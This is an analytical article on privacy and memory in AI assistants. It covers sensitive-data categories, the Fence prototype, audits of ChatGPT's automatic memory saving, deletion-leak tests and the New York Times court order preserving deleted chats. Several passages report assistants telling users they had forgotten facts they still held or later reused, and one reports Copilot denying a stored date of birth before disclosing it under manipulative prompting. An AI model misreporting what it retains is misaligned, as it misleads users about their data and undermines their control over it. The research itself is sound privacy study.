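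Three researchers independently sorted 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories of information. Two of them then sorted the rest and added a fifteenth category, for stigmatized activities. After 96 people had contributed 143 incidents, no new categories were appearing, so the team recruited 50 more people as a check, and everything they described fit the existing categories.

| Category | Examples |
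|---|---|
| Identifying information | Name, address, account details |
| Health | Symptoms, diagnoses, therapy |
| Finances | Debt, income, hardship |
| Legal and administrative matters | Lawsuits, immigration, disciplinary cases |
| Career-sensitive information | Job searches, poor performance |
| Sex and the intimate body | Fertility, sexual concerns |
| Romantic relationships | Breakups, jealousy, cheating |
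| Family and close relations | Private facts about children or parents |
| Risky relationships with others | Conflict with friends or coworkers |
| Emotional vulnerability | Loneliness, shame, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Trauma and adverse events | Abuse, bereavement, eviction |
| Stigmatized activities | Drug use, rule-breaking |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, racialized experiences |
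| Beliefs | Religion, politics, moral views |

Several of these match legal lists of sensitive data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about health, ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, and sex life, among other things. California's privacy law also lists precise location, account credentials and financial information. But neither list clearly covers feeling ugly, falling out with a friend or spending a night writing about being lonely.

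The gap exists partly because the legal lists sort information by type, while people's regrets often depended on circumstances. Xu and colleagues describe a user who is happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are job hunting while still employed. Both facts are about work, but only the second could get the user into trouble.

Legal lists largely guard against what other people might do with information, such as discriminating against someone or stealing from them. Some participants feared exposure too, but they also worried that a disclosure would stay in their profile and affect the assistant's later answers. For example, a person who called themselves a failure after a bad week may not want career advice based on that remark months later.

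Information outside these lists still has some legal protection. The GDPR also requires companies to limit the personal data they keep and gives people a right to have it erased. But, as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how an assistant should decide what to remember from a conversation.

So providers decide what to keep out of memory. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory, with stricter limits on government identifiers and financial account numbers. The setting's public description doesn't mention emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, conflicts with others, adverse events or career troubles. OpenAI warns that sensitive information may appear in ChatGPT's memory.

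The survey can't show how many users have such regrets, because the team turned away people who had none. For the same reason, the team didn't use the number of incidents in each category to measure how common it is. Participants could also report only what they had noticed. A user whose assistant has inferred a health condition without saying so has nothing to regret until the inference comes up, so finding such cases requires audits of stored memories.

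### Fit to say and unfit to keep

A theory of privacy called contextual integrity helps explain these incidents. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in 2004, and Xu and colleagues cite it. Settings where people share information, such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship, have their own expectations about how it moves. Under this theory, moving information in a way that violates those expectations breaches privacy. Whether that has happened depends on who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves.

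A patient who tells a doctor about their drinking expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. The patient shared this willingly, but their expectations depend on who receives it and on what terms.

In the earlier case of the payroll manager who asked an assistant about forgetting meetings and names, even the recipient stays the same. The payroll manager mentioned the lapses to find out whether they were normal. Weeks later, the same assistant uses them while helping to rehearse a job interview. Under contextual integrity, mentioning the lapses was appropriate, but keeping them and using them in the rehearsal may be a breach, because the payroll manager shared them for a different purpose. Someone who thinks of privacy as secrecy would find nothing wrong, because no new person or company has learned anything.

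The theory also explains why a list of sensitive topics will always be a rough guide. An allergy is health information, but many people would want an assistant that suggests recipes to remember it. The theory doesn't settle what the expectations should be, though, and people don't yet agree on what to expect from assistants. One participant in a later part of Xu and colleagues' study compared AI to a stranger who knows everything, and didn't mind it knowing facts that any stranger could see, such as race. Another wanted the assistant to get to know them a little. A third treated some emotional messages like diary entries and didn't want the assistant to bring them up later.

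One way to stop facts from moving between settings is to keep the settings apart. Two people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to switch between identities or personas, each with its own memory, and the researchers recommended separate workspaces along these lines. Unlike an off-the-record mode, separate workspaces would help someone with a long illness, who may want the assistant to remember all their test results but never mention them at work.

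### Choosing before speaking

Users have to choose an off-the-record mode before they start, while regret usually comes after they have said something.

It is easier to know in advance when you will want privacy in a browser than in a conversation with an AI assistant. Habib and colleagues found that people typically opened a private window for a particular task, such as logging in to a second account, and then went back to normal browsing. Someone who wants to hide a present from their partner knows this before searching for it. In a conversation, users can less easily predict what they will reveal, because the assistant asks questions and they add details to get a better answer.

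In some of the incidents, participants had shared more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. In others, they had not thought about storage while typing, or only found out afterwards that the assistant had kept something. A mode that people must think ahead to use is least likely to help in these situations.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found a similar pattern by observing ten people use a chatbot for tasks whose materials included sensitive details. Eight showed no sign of thinking about protecting these details and shared most of them. One left out a few at first and then stopped doing so, and one barely used the chatbot. When the researchers added a panel that flagged sensitive details before a message was sent, four people began removing some of them by hand, but five still tried to send everything. The details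 came from the study's materials, so people may have cared less than they would about their own secrets. Still, people who don't consider privacy while busy with a task are unlikely to have opened a temporary chat for it.

To get around the problem, Zhang and colleagues suggest reversing the default, so that a new conversation starts without memory and the user has to turn it on. The user could then decide to keep something after seeing what the conversation contained. This would be less convenient for people who like an assistant that knows them, since they would have to remember to turn memory on. Xu and colleagues tried to solve the problem without asking for a decision in each chat.

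### A rule set in advance

Their prototype, Fence, lets users decide once which of the 15 categories should stay out of memory and applies the decision automatically. All the categories are protected at the start, and users turn off protection for the ones they want the assistant to remember. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model running on the local computer, checks each message against the categories as it arrives. If a message falls into a protected category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory, but the assistant can still use the information to answer in the current chat.

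A protected conversation starts in a state called Vanishing. It stays in the chat list for 24 hours by default, or up to a week if the user prefers, and then Fence deletes it from the list and from its own database. The user can switch it to Protected, which keeps it in the history but out of memory, or to Normal, which allows it into memory. A banner above the text box lists the categories that triggered the rule. For instance, if a user mentions a recent breakup and asks whether to see a doctor, the banner lists emotional vulnerability, romantic relationships and health.

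Fence provides two of the protections of a full off-the-record mode: the assistant doesn't remember the conversation, and the conversation disappears from the list after a while. It doesn't control the provider's copies of the conversation or their use in training. The prototype gets its replies from Google's Gemini, so Google's servers still receive the messages. Xu and colleagues deliberately left training, staff access and data breaches out of the design, and a real product would need separate promises about them.

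The team tried Fence with 15 people who used AI at least weekly and had wanted an assistant to forget something. In a one-hour video session, each person used two versions of the same app, in varying order. One had ordinary controls for reviewing and deleting saved memories, and the other added Fence. Both contained an invented account history with 12 saved memories and 8 past chats. Participants sent a prepared message based on their own experience of wanting something forgotten, then did whatever they thought would stop the assistant from keeping it.

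With the ordinary controls, only three people found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Asking is natural in a conversational product, but the user then has to trust the assistant's answer. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant didn't believe the assistant.

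Participants rated each version after trying it. The table gives the median ratings, with p-values adjusted for testing four measures at once.

| Rating | Scale | Ordinary controls | Fence | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity about memory | 1–5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.028 |
| Trust | 1–5 | 3 | 4 | 0.036 |
| Ease of use | 1–7 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort | 1–9 | 4 | 3 | 0.288 |

Twelve of the 15 participants found Fence clearer. Mental effort fell a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the interviews, people were glad not to have to monitor the assistant's memory, but they now had to choose categories and decide when to overrule the system.

 

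The trial compared Fence with cleaning up afterwards, so it doesn't show that a standing rule works better than an off-the-record mode for someone who remembers to use one. Part of the gain in clarity may also have come from Fence's introductory screens, which explained how memory worked. The ordinary version is also somewhat dated, because by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of individual memories, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*.

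In Xu and colleagues' study, all 15 categories were protected by default. Of the 15 participants, 11 turned off protection for at least one category, which suggests that most people want an assistant to remember some sensitive things. Xu and colleagues take the other four participants' full protection as a sign of how much people want kept out, but those four only had to leave the default settings alone.

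The ratings also measure how safe people felt in a single session with an invented problem, so they can't show whether people would keep using Fence for months or notice if it failed. One participant proposed a sensible check, which is to open a new chat and ask about both an ordinary conversation and a protected one. If the assistant recalls only the ordinary one, that is better evidence that Fence worked than a failure to recall the protected one would be by itself.

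Xu and colleagues recommend that the system keep a record of each decision, including the category, the result and the message that triggered the rule. Users could then check the rule without relying on the assistant's account of itself. But a record that quotes the message would preserve what the user wanted deleted, so it would have to be deleted with the chat.

### False alarms and whole conversations

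Fence depends on a model recognizing the right messages. To test this, the team collected 1,300 messages: 50 invented ones and 20 from real users for each of 15 categories, plus 250 that contained nothing sensitive. Three researchers decided whether each message belonged in each category, which made 19,500 yes-or-no decisions, and the majority view counted as correct.

The team then measured recall, the share of true matches that a model caught, and precision, the share of its flags that were right:

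recall = caught / (caught + missed)

precision = caught / (caught + false alarms)

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% |

Fence uses Qwen3.5-9B, which missed about 18% of the matches, and roughly a third of its flags were wrong. The larger models missed far fewer but raised false alarms at a similar rate. All four models did much worse on the 7% of decisions where the researchers disagreed, such as whether a severe workplace injury counts as a traumatic event. Better models may not help much with those decisions, because the categories are unclear.

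Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because about one decision in ten was a true match in the test, and most people's messages are less sensitive than the test messages. If only one in fifty were a match, Qwen's error rates would give a precision of about 27%. Some false alarms do no harm, though. If the model wrongly adds "family" to a message about a breakup, Fence would have protected the conversation anyway. The published figures pool all the decisions, so they don't show how many ordinary conversations the system would exclude, which is the number that matters most to users.

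Even a low rate of false alarms can exclude many long conversations, because one flagged message is enough to exclude the whole chat. If a model wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages and its mistakes are independent, it would exclude 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of ordinary chats with 50 messages. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Xu and colleagues argue that a cautious system is still the better choice, because a user can add back something Fence left out, while a memory is hard to undo once it has formed. Several participants agreed and were willing to accept some overprotection. The argument is convincing for the Protected state, which keeps the conversation. It is weaker for Vanishing, the default, because a user who misses the banner could lose a day's work to a false alarm. Starting in the Protected state would avoid this, though the chat would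 stay visible to anyone else who uses the account.

Even a correct flag can exclude too much. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. The same participant had chats that ran for months or years and didn't want to lose all that context over one remark. If the payroll manager mentioned the memory lapses in the tenth message of a chat about a spreadsheet, the assistant would forget the spreadsheet too.

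Another participant suggested removing only the sensitive details. That is hard because the assistant's later replies may repeat them. But a remark can affect only later replies, so a system could keep the first nine messages and exclude everything from the tenth onwards, as long as it also removed any memories saved since then. The user would keep most of the work on the spreadsheet and could take the chat off the record when they realized they needed to.

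## What studies of real accounts show about memory

How much people need an off-the-record mode depends on how often an assistant saves things without being asked. Companies don't publish that figure, but for a while researchers could work it out from records that ChatGPT users downloaded from their accounts. Two teams did this through data donation, in which people request their records from a company and give them to researchers.

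### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed records from 80 ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe and the United States. At the time, ChatGPT saved a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call left a line in the conversation record. The team searched for lines confirming an update and traced each one back to the memory text ChatGPT had sent to the tool and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

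The researchers counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained a term such as "remember", "save", "store" or "forget". Only 84 messages (4%) did, so ChatGPT saved the other 96% of memories without a detectable request. This crude word search could miss requests such as "keep this in mind for next time". All the trigger terms quoted in the paper are also English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

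Zaman and Hoque handled languages better and got almost the same result. Their audit covers 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used the same tool records to find 7,051 memories from 766 people, and looked for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To catch typing errors, they also accepted phrases at least 80% similar to a known request, a threshold they chose after reading 200 messages. By this count, ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the memories without being asked.

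Both searches could miss unusually worded requests, but even if each missed half of all requests, more than 90% of the memories would still be automatic.

Users would also have struggled to guess which remarks ChatGPT would keep. In the conversations where Dash and colleagues found memories, about one user message in eleven led to a saved memory. When saving is automatic, users have to act to keep a conversation out of memory, for example by opening a temporary chat beforehand or deleting the memory afterwards.

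### What the memories contained

Dash and colleagues gave the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label each memory. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing the specially protected kinds, most often health data. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories and agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model 74%, so the 28% is a rough figure. That figure also depends on a narrow reading of the law, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably covers nearly every memory in a named account.

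The team found psychological information in 52% of the memories, using categories from research on how people understand other minds. The labels were more reliable here, with 93% agreement between the researchers and the model, but the categories are broad. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which can be any preference or goal. One memory in the paper describes a fear of failure over career decisions, which is much more revealing than a preference for short answers.

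Zaman and Hoque concentrated on health. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to label the conversations, and it identified personal health data in 21.31% of them. About two-thirds of these were low-risk, such as a question about diet or an age given as background. They instructed the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a parent who asked about a fever without mentioning the child would count. The model rated 3.62% of all conversations as high or extreme risk because they included details such as a stigmatized condition, a named clinic or a patient number.

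Their figures for memories are harder to interpret. The model labelled 41% of memories as health disclosures but scored 82% as "no risk", a score meant for text with no personal health data, so some of the labels or scores must be wrong. Most of the health labels went to details such as age or occupation, which may explain the conflict. Dash and colleagues' results imply that only about 4% of memories contained health data as the GDPR defines it. The two groups of users differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as health information.

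Zaman and Hoque report that their model's labels were right in 94% of 200 cases. Their reviewers judged labels that the model had already assigned and explained, while the researchers in the other study labelled memories independently. People may be more inclined to accept an answer that comes with a plausible reason, so the 94% isn't directly comparable with the other study's 74%.

### Whether the memories were accurate

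Dash and colleagues describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said. This figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so a mistake in one memory could make a later one look well grounded. When each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It put 77% in the top two grades, which covered direct statements by the user and paraphrases of them. It rated 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories got low ratings because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went beyond what the user had said, as when a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

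That guess is harmless, but the same process could record a question asked for a friend as a fact about the user. Someone cleaning up their saved memories afterwards would have to look for things they never said.

### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that acts on a message before the assistant receives it. It uses open models to predict what ChatGPT might remember, warns the user, and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

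The team tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had produced memories. With one model setup, GPT-4o judged the new version more private than the original in 94.4% of cases, and the researchers thought the answers remained as useful in 87%. With another setup, the figures were 100% and 91%. The privacy test was easy to pass, since the new version only had to reveal less than the original. The team didn't test whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from the new version.

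Unlike an off-the-record mode, a rewording tool that runs on the user's own device keeps the personal detail from reaching the provider, so the provider can't store it or train on it. But the detail may matter to the answer, as the payroll manager's age does. The provider also still learns the topic, and several questions about quitting cannabis would give it a fairly clear profile of the user even if none contained the word "I".

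### Why donated records can't test the mode

Both audits describe ChatGPT's older saved memories. With background synthesis, no single message triggers each entry, so the researchers' tracing method wouldn't work. Zaman and Hoque add that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's exports no longer contained memory entries by September 2026. The finding about automatic saving still applies, because background synthesis is designed to work without requests. The percentages for health or psychological content may be quite different now.

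The exports probably leave out temporary chats too. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download includes "your chat history and other relevant account data", and a temporary chat stays out of that history unless the user saves it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) lists the files received from the larger group of 300 donors that the 80 came from. The list includes profile details, conversations, shared links, feedback and uploaded files, but has no category for temporary chats.

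Neither document explicitly says that exports exclude temporary chats. A user could check by typing a distinctive phrase in a temporary chat, requesting an export the same day and searching it for the phrase. Finding the phrase would show that OpenAI had kept a copy, but not finding it would show little, because OpenAI says it may hold a copy for 30 days whether or not the user can download it.

If exports do omit temporary chats, the two audits would miss even a serious failure of the mode. The researchers found memories through records inside conversations, so if ChatGPT wrongly saved something from a temporary chat, the record would be in a conversation they never received.

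### Planting facts and asking for them back

Researchers can test an assistant's memory by telling it invented facts and checking whether it later repeats them. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used this method in *FORGETMENOT* to test deletion in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, choosing rare but plausible values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they worked these details into ordinary conversations on free accounts, then asked about each one, for instance "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly."

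They asked once after deleting the chats but keeping the memories, and again after deleting both and waiting 48 hours. The table shows how often four of the assistants answered these direct questions correctly. In the last two columns, the details came from pasted text that contained words such as "remember".

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: memory kept | Ordinary chats: all deleted | Pasted text: memory kept | Pasted text: all deleted |
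|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

After full deletion, Replika still answered correctly 13.4% of the time for ordinary chats and 17.8% for pasted text. ChatGPT also disclosed details after deletion, including ulcerative colitis, estrangement from parents and the approval of a work visa.

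These are the best-documented failures of memory controls so far, but the rates may include lucky guesses. Jarin and colleagues report no comparison account that had never received the details, and some details, such as gender, language or relationship status, are easy to guess. An assistant is very unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis, so some of the leaks must be real, but the true rate could be well below 26.7%.

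Slow or incomplete deletion may also explain part of the leakage. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates take time to propagate, and a 48-hour wait can't distinguish a delay from a permanent failure. On its help page, OpenAI also tells users to remove the information from ChatGPT's memory summary. Jarin and colleagues describe deleting chats and saved memories but don't mention the summary, so a synthesized profile may have survived. Gemini didn't offer them the option, described in its documentation, to delete all memories. The researchers couldn't be sure they had deleted everything, and ordinary users are even less likely to be.

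Ohrimenko, who found in a test that Copilot brought back a deleted fact, documented similar failures in ChatGPT and Gemini. For example, a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it used the fact again in the next exchange. The companies acknowledged the reports.

Leftover memories can also reach other people. In a separate demonstration with memory on, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to an outside address. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the current session.

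### Testing an off-the-record chat

An outsider could adapt Jarin and colleagues' method to test temporary or incognito chats, which their study didn't cover. A tester could mention in an off-the-record chat that their boat is called the *Tin Marigold*, and in a regular chat that their bicycle is called *Lord Pemberley*. Later, in new regular chats with memory on, the tester would ask for both names. A coin toss should decide which fact goes into which chat, in case one is easier to remember.

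The bicycle is the control. If the assistant recalls neither name, the tester learns almost nothing about the mode. The tester should also ask about a caravan they have never mentioned, to see how often the assistant makes up an answer. The assistant is very unlikely to guess names this odd, so a single leak would be strong evidence that the mode had failed, provided the name had not come up anywhere else.

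A clean result is weaker evidence. Suppose the tester repeats the exercise with 60 new facts and the assistant recalls none of those from off-the-record chats. If the mode leaks a fact with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest leak rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which such luck would happen one time in 20:

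(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The mode could therefore still leak up to about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a leak, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of leak-free trials.

Even these limits assume that the assistant would always repeat a fact it had kept. If it recalls only a fraction r of the control facts, and leaked facts are equally hard to recall, the limit becomes 0.049/r. At ChatGPT's 35% recall with memory kept, the limit would be 14%. At Claude's 10%, it would be nearly 50%, so a mode that failed almost half the time could pass the test.

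The trials must also be independent. Sixty questions about one boat count as one trial, and 60 facts in one account may all depend on the same setting or software version. Gemini, for example, leaked nothing after deletion in about 500 answers (83 details, two invented people and three rounds of questions). The simple formula would put its leak rate below 1%, but it leaked 7.9% in the second condition. Testing 60 accounts with one fact each would be better than testing one account with 60 facts, though much more work.

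The wording of the tester's questions also affects what an assistant reveals. When chats were deleted but memories kept, specific questions uncovered details that the assistants' own memory pages didn't show, with a gap of 31 percentage points for ChatGPT. Specific questions also revealed far more than "What do you remember about me?" In one case Copilot denied having a date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it when prompted more manipulatively. So the tester should ask for the boat's name, and in another chat ask the assistant to design a sign for the boat. It would be sensible to ask again after a day, a week and a little over a month, since background synthesis may not run at once.

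The tester can also check whether an unpersonalized temporary chat ignores existing memories by mentioning the boat in a regular chat, then asking for its name in the temporary one.

### What a recall test misses

Asking the assistant for the boat's name can't reveal whether the provider kept a copy of the chat for 30 days, whether a human reviewer read it, or whether it was later used in training. Checking for these requires different tests.

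A fact could also influence the assistant without the assistant repeating it. If the payroll manager discussed memory lapses off the record and the assistant later gave them slower, more cautious explanations, asking it about the lapses would not reveal the connection. A tester could ask the same harmless questions from matched accounts, only some of which had held the sensitive chat, and compare the replies. But replies vary anyway, so detecting a slight change in tone would take many accounts.

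In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested a modified version of Google's open model Gemma 3. Ramesh tracked which parts of the model's conversation memory belonged to each exchange, so that the system could exclude those parts on request. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. Yet a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already affected the parts that remained. The experiment was small, with only eight records in the main test, but it separates an assistant that no longer repeats a fact from one that no longer holds any trace of it, which users might easily confuse.

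A recall test also can't detect data sent to advertisers or analytics companies, but an outsider can detect some of it by recording the traffic that leaves the browser. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and repeated the prompt in private mode on those that had one, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In normal chats, 17 of the 20 shared information with at least one outside company. Claude, for example, put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, which a customer-support widget then collected. Private modes substantially reduced this tracking.

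That is direct evidence that the modes do something useful beyond hiding a chat from the user's history. But it comes from one short prompt per session and covers only traffic that the browser sends straight to other companies. In normal chats, Jazlan and colleagues also saw ChatGPT send analytics data to OpenAI's own web address, with fields associated with two outside analytics services. A browser recording can't show whether OpenAI passed that data on.

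## Court orders and enforcement cases

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, but lawyers in a lawsuit can demand internal records and question employees under oath. Some of the best evidence about what happens to excluded conversations comes from court files. Courts can also change how providers handle these conversations. For more than four months in 2025, a US court order barred OpenAI from deleting consumers' temporary chats.

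### Why a newspaper wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. They claimed OpenAI had copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for people who hadn't paid to read them. Chat logs could show how often ChatGPT did this.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence in the case, refused, but asked OpenAI's lawyers about a hypothetical user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all their chats. She asked whether that wouldn't remove the evidence the publishers were looking for.

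The question is partly statistical. Nobody could read the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI had kept, so the parties planned to study a sample, which would be fair only if the deleted chats resembled the remaining ones. Suppose users delete 10% of chats, and a copied article appears in one deleted chat in 1,000 but only one remaining chat in 10,000. The rate across all chats is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

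To illustrate with invented numbers, a sample of 20 million remaining chats would contain about 2,000 with copied articles, while a fair sample would contain about 3,800. OpenAI later compared deleted and retained chats on the court's instructions, but the results are blacked out in the public court papers.

### The order of 13 May 2025

The publishers renewed their request in May, and this time they succeeded. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order doesn't mention temporary chats, but it covered them because OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days.

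OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. Wang (2025) refused the next day in a second *Order*, partly because the company still hadn't answered the hypothetical about the user who deletes everything. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), the judge repeatedly said the order was not permanent and the data would not become public.

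OpenAI (2025) then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that ordinary people read their articles through ChatGPT, or that anyone who did was more likely to delete the chats. The Times had admitted that its examples of copied articles didn't reflect how the average person uses ChatGPT. Based on what it called an implicit concession by the publishers, OpenAI calculated that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. The order overrode the choices of people who had trusted ChatGPT with their finances, relationships and business secrets.

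OpenAI was right that the publishers were guessing, but their guess was hard to test without keeping some of the deleted chats. OpenAI's percentage is also less impressive than it looks, since 0.006% of ten billion chats is 600,000. A narrower order could have required OpenAI to keep a random sample of the deleted chats, perhaps one in a thousand for a few weeks. That would probably have answered Wang's question with far less harm to users.

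Stein let the order stand on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This should worry anyone who relies on an off-the-record mode, because users' wish to delete certain chats had become a reason to preserve them.

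### Data that was never stored

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the customers affected by the order as those on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most users of its API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies.

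Wang clarified at the May hearing that the order excluded enterprise customers, but another judge might have decided otherwise. Zero-retention customers didn't depend on a judge's decision, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. For someone designing an off-the-record mode, the most useful lesson of the dispute is that a promise to delete a chat in 30 days holds only if no court intervenes before then.

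Even a company that stores nothing can face such an order. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharers, to start saving visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. The order was unusual, but it was possible because TorrentSpy's servers could read the data. A similar order would be harder to make against a provider that can't read its users' chats.

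A shorter retention period helps too, because an order can only cover copies that still exist when it arrives. The data that OpenAI set aside goes back to April 2025, although the order came in mid-May, presumably because chats deleted in the previous 30 days were still on its servers. If OpenAI had kept them for 72 hours, as Google does with Gemini's temporary chats, the order would have covered only a few days of earlier deletions.

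### What OpenAI still holds

OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. Under their agreement in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI would keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that preservation continued for certain accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named.

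If the payroll manager had used a temporary chat in Boston in June 2025 to ask about memory lapses, OpenAI might therefore still have the conversation. The agreement would have allowed OpenAI to delete it if they had been in Paris.

The order overrode only the promise about retention. According to OpenAI, it stores the preserved data separately, a small legal and security team can use it only to meet legal obligations, and the order didn't change users' training settings. The payroll manager's chat wouldn't reappear in their history or influence ChatGPT's later replies. But OpenAI would still have it, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

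### Twenty million conversations

The publishers did obtain chats, but from a different pool. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and removed names and other identifying details.

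OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld this decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The risk of disclosure isn't limited to ChatGPT, since Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in litigation, according to OpenAI's page.

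The sample of 20 million contained no temporary chats, deleted chats or Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. An American who used a temporary chat in mid-2024 was therefore better protected than one who used an ordinary chat. OpenAI would normally have erased the temporary chat long before the preservation order.

People whose ordinary chats were in the sample had to rely on the removal of identifying details for privacy. Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how well this worked. Removing those details without ruining the evidence is also hard. The version of the sample OpenAI handed over in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January.

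### Did OpenAI obey the order?

In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including over a million that it had already selected for the sample of 20 million and then had to replace. They quote Wang as saying in February 2026 that whether OpenAI had complied was still an "ongoing issue".

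OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer and API conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The publishers' claims remain allegations. The main copyright question was also undecided on 2 November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims without a trial.

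If the publishers are right, OpenAI disobeyed a judge's order by deleting some users' records as it had promised them. More than a year later, the two sides were still arguing about whether OpenAI had deleted certain records, despite having lawyers, expert witnesses and sworn testimony. An ordinary user without those resources has little chance of finding out whether a company has deleted their records.

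The publishers' motion also quotes OpenAI telling the court in May 2026 that it has a "30-day preservation period" even for material marked for deletion, "so that we can go back". This suggests that OpenAI routinely keeps copies of temporary chats and can consult them, although its help page states only that it "may" keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days.

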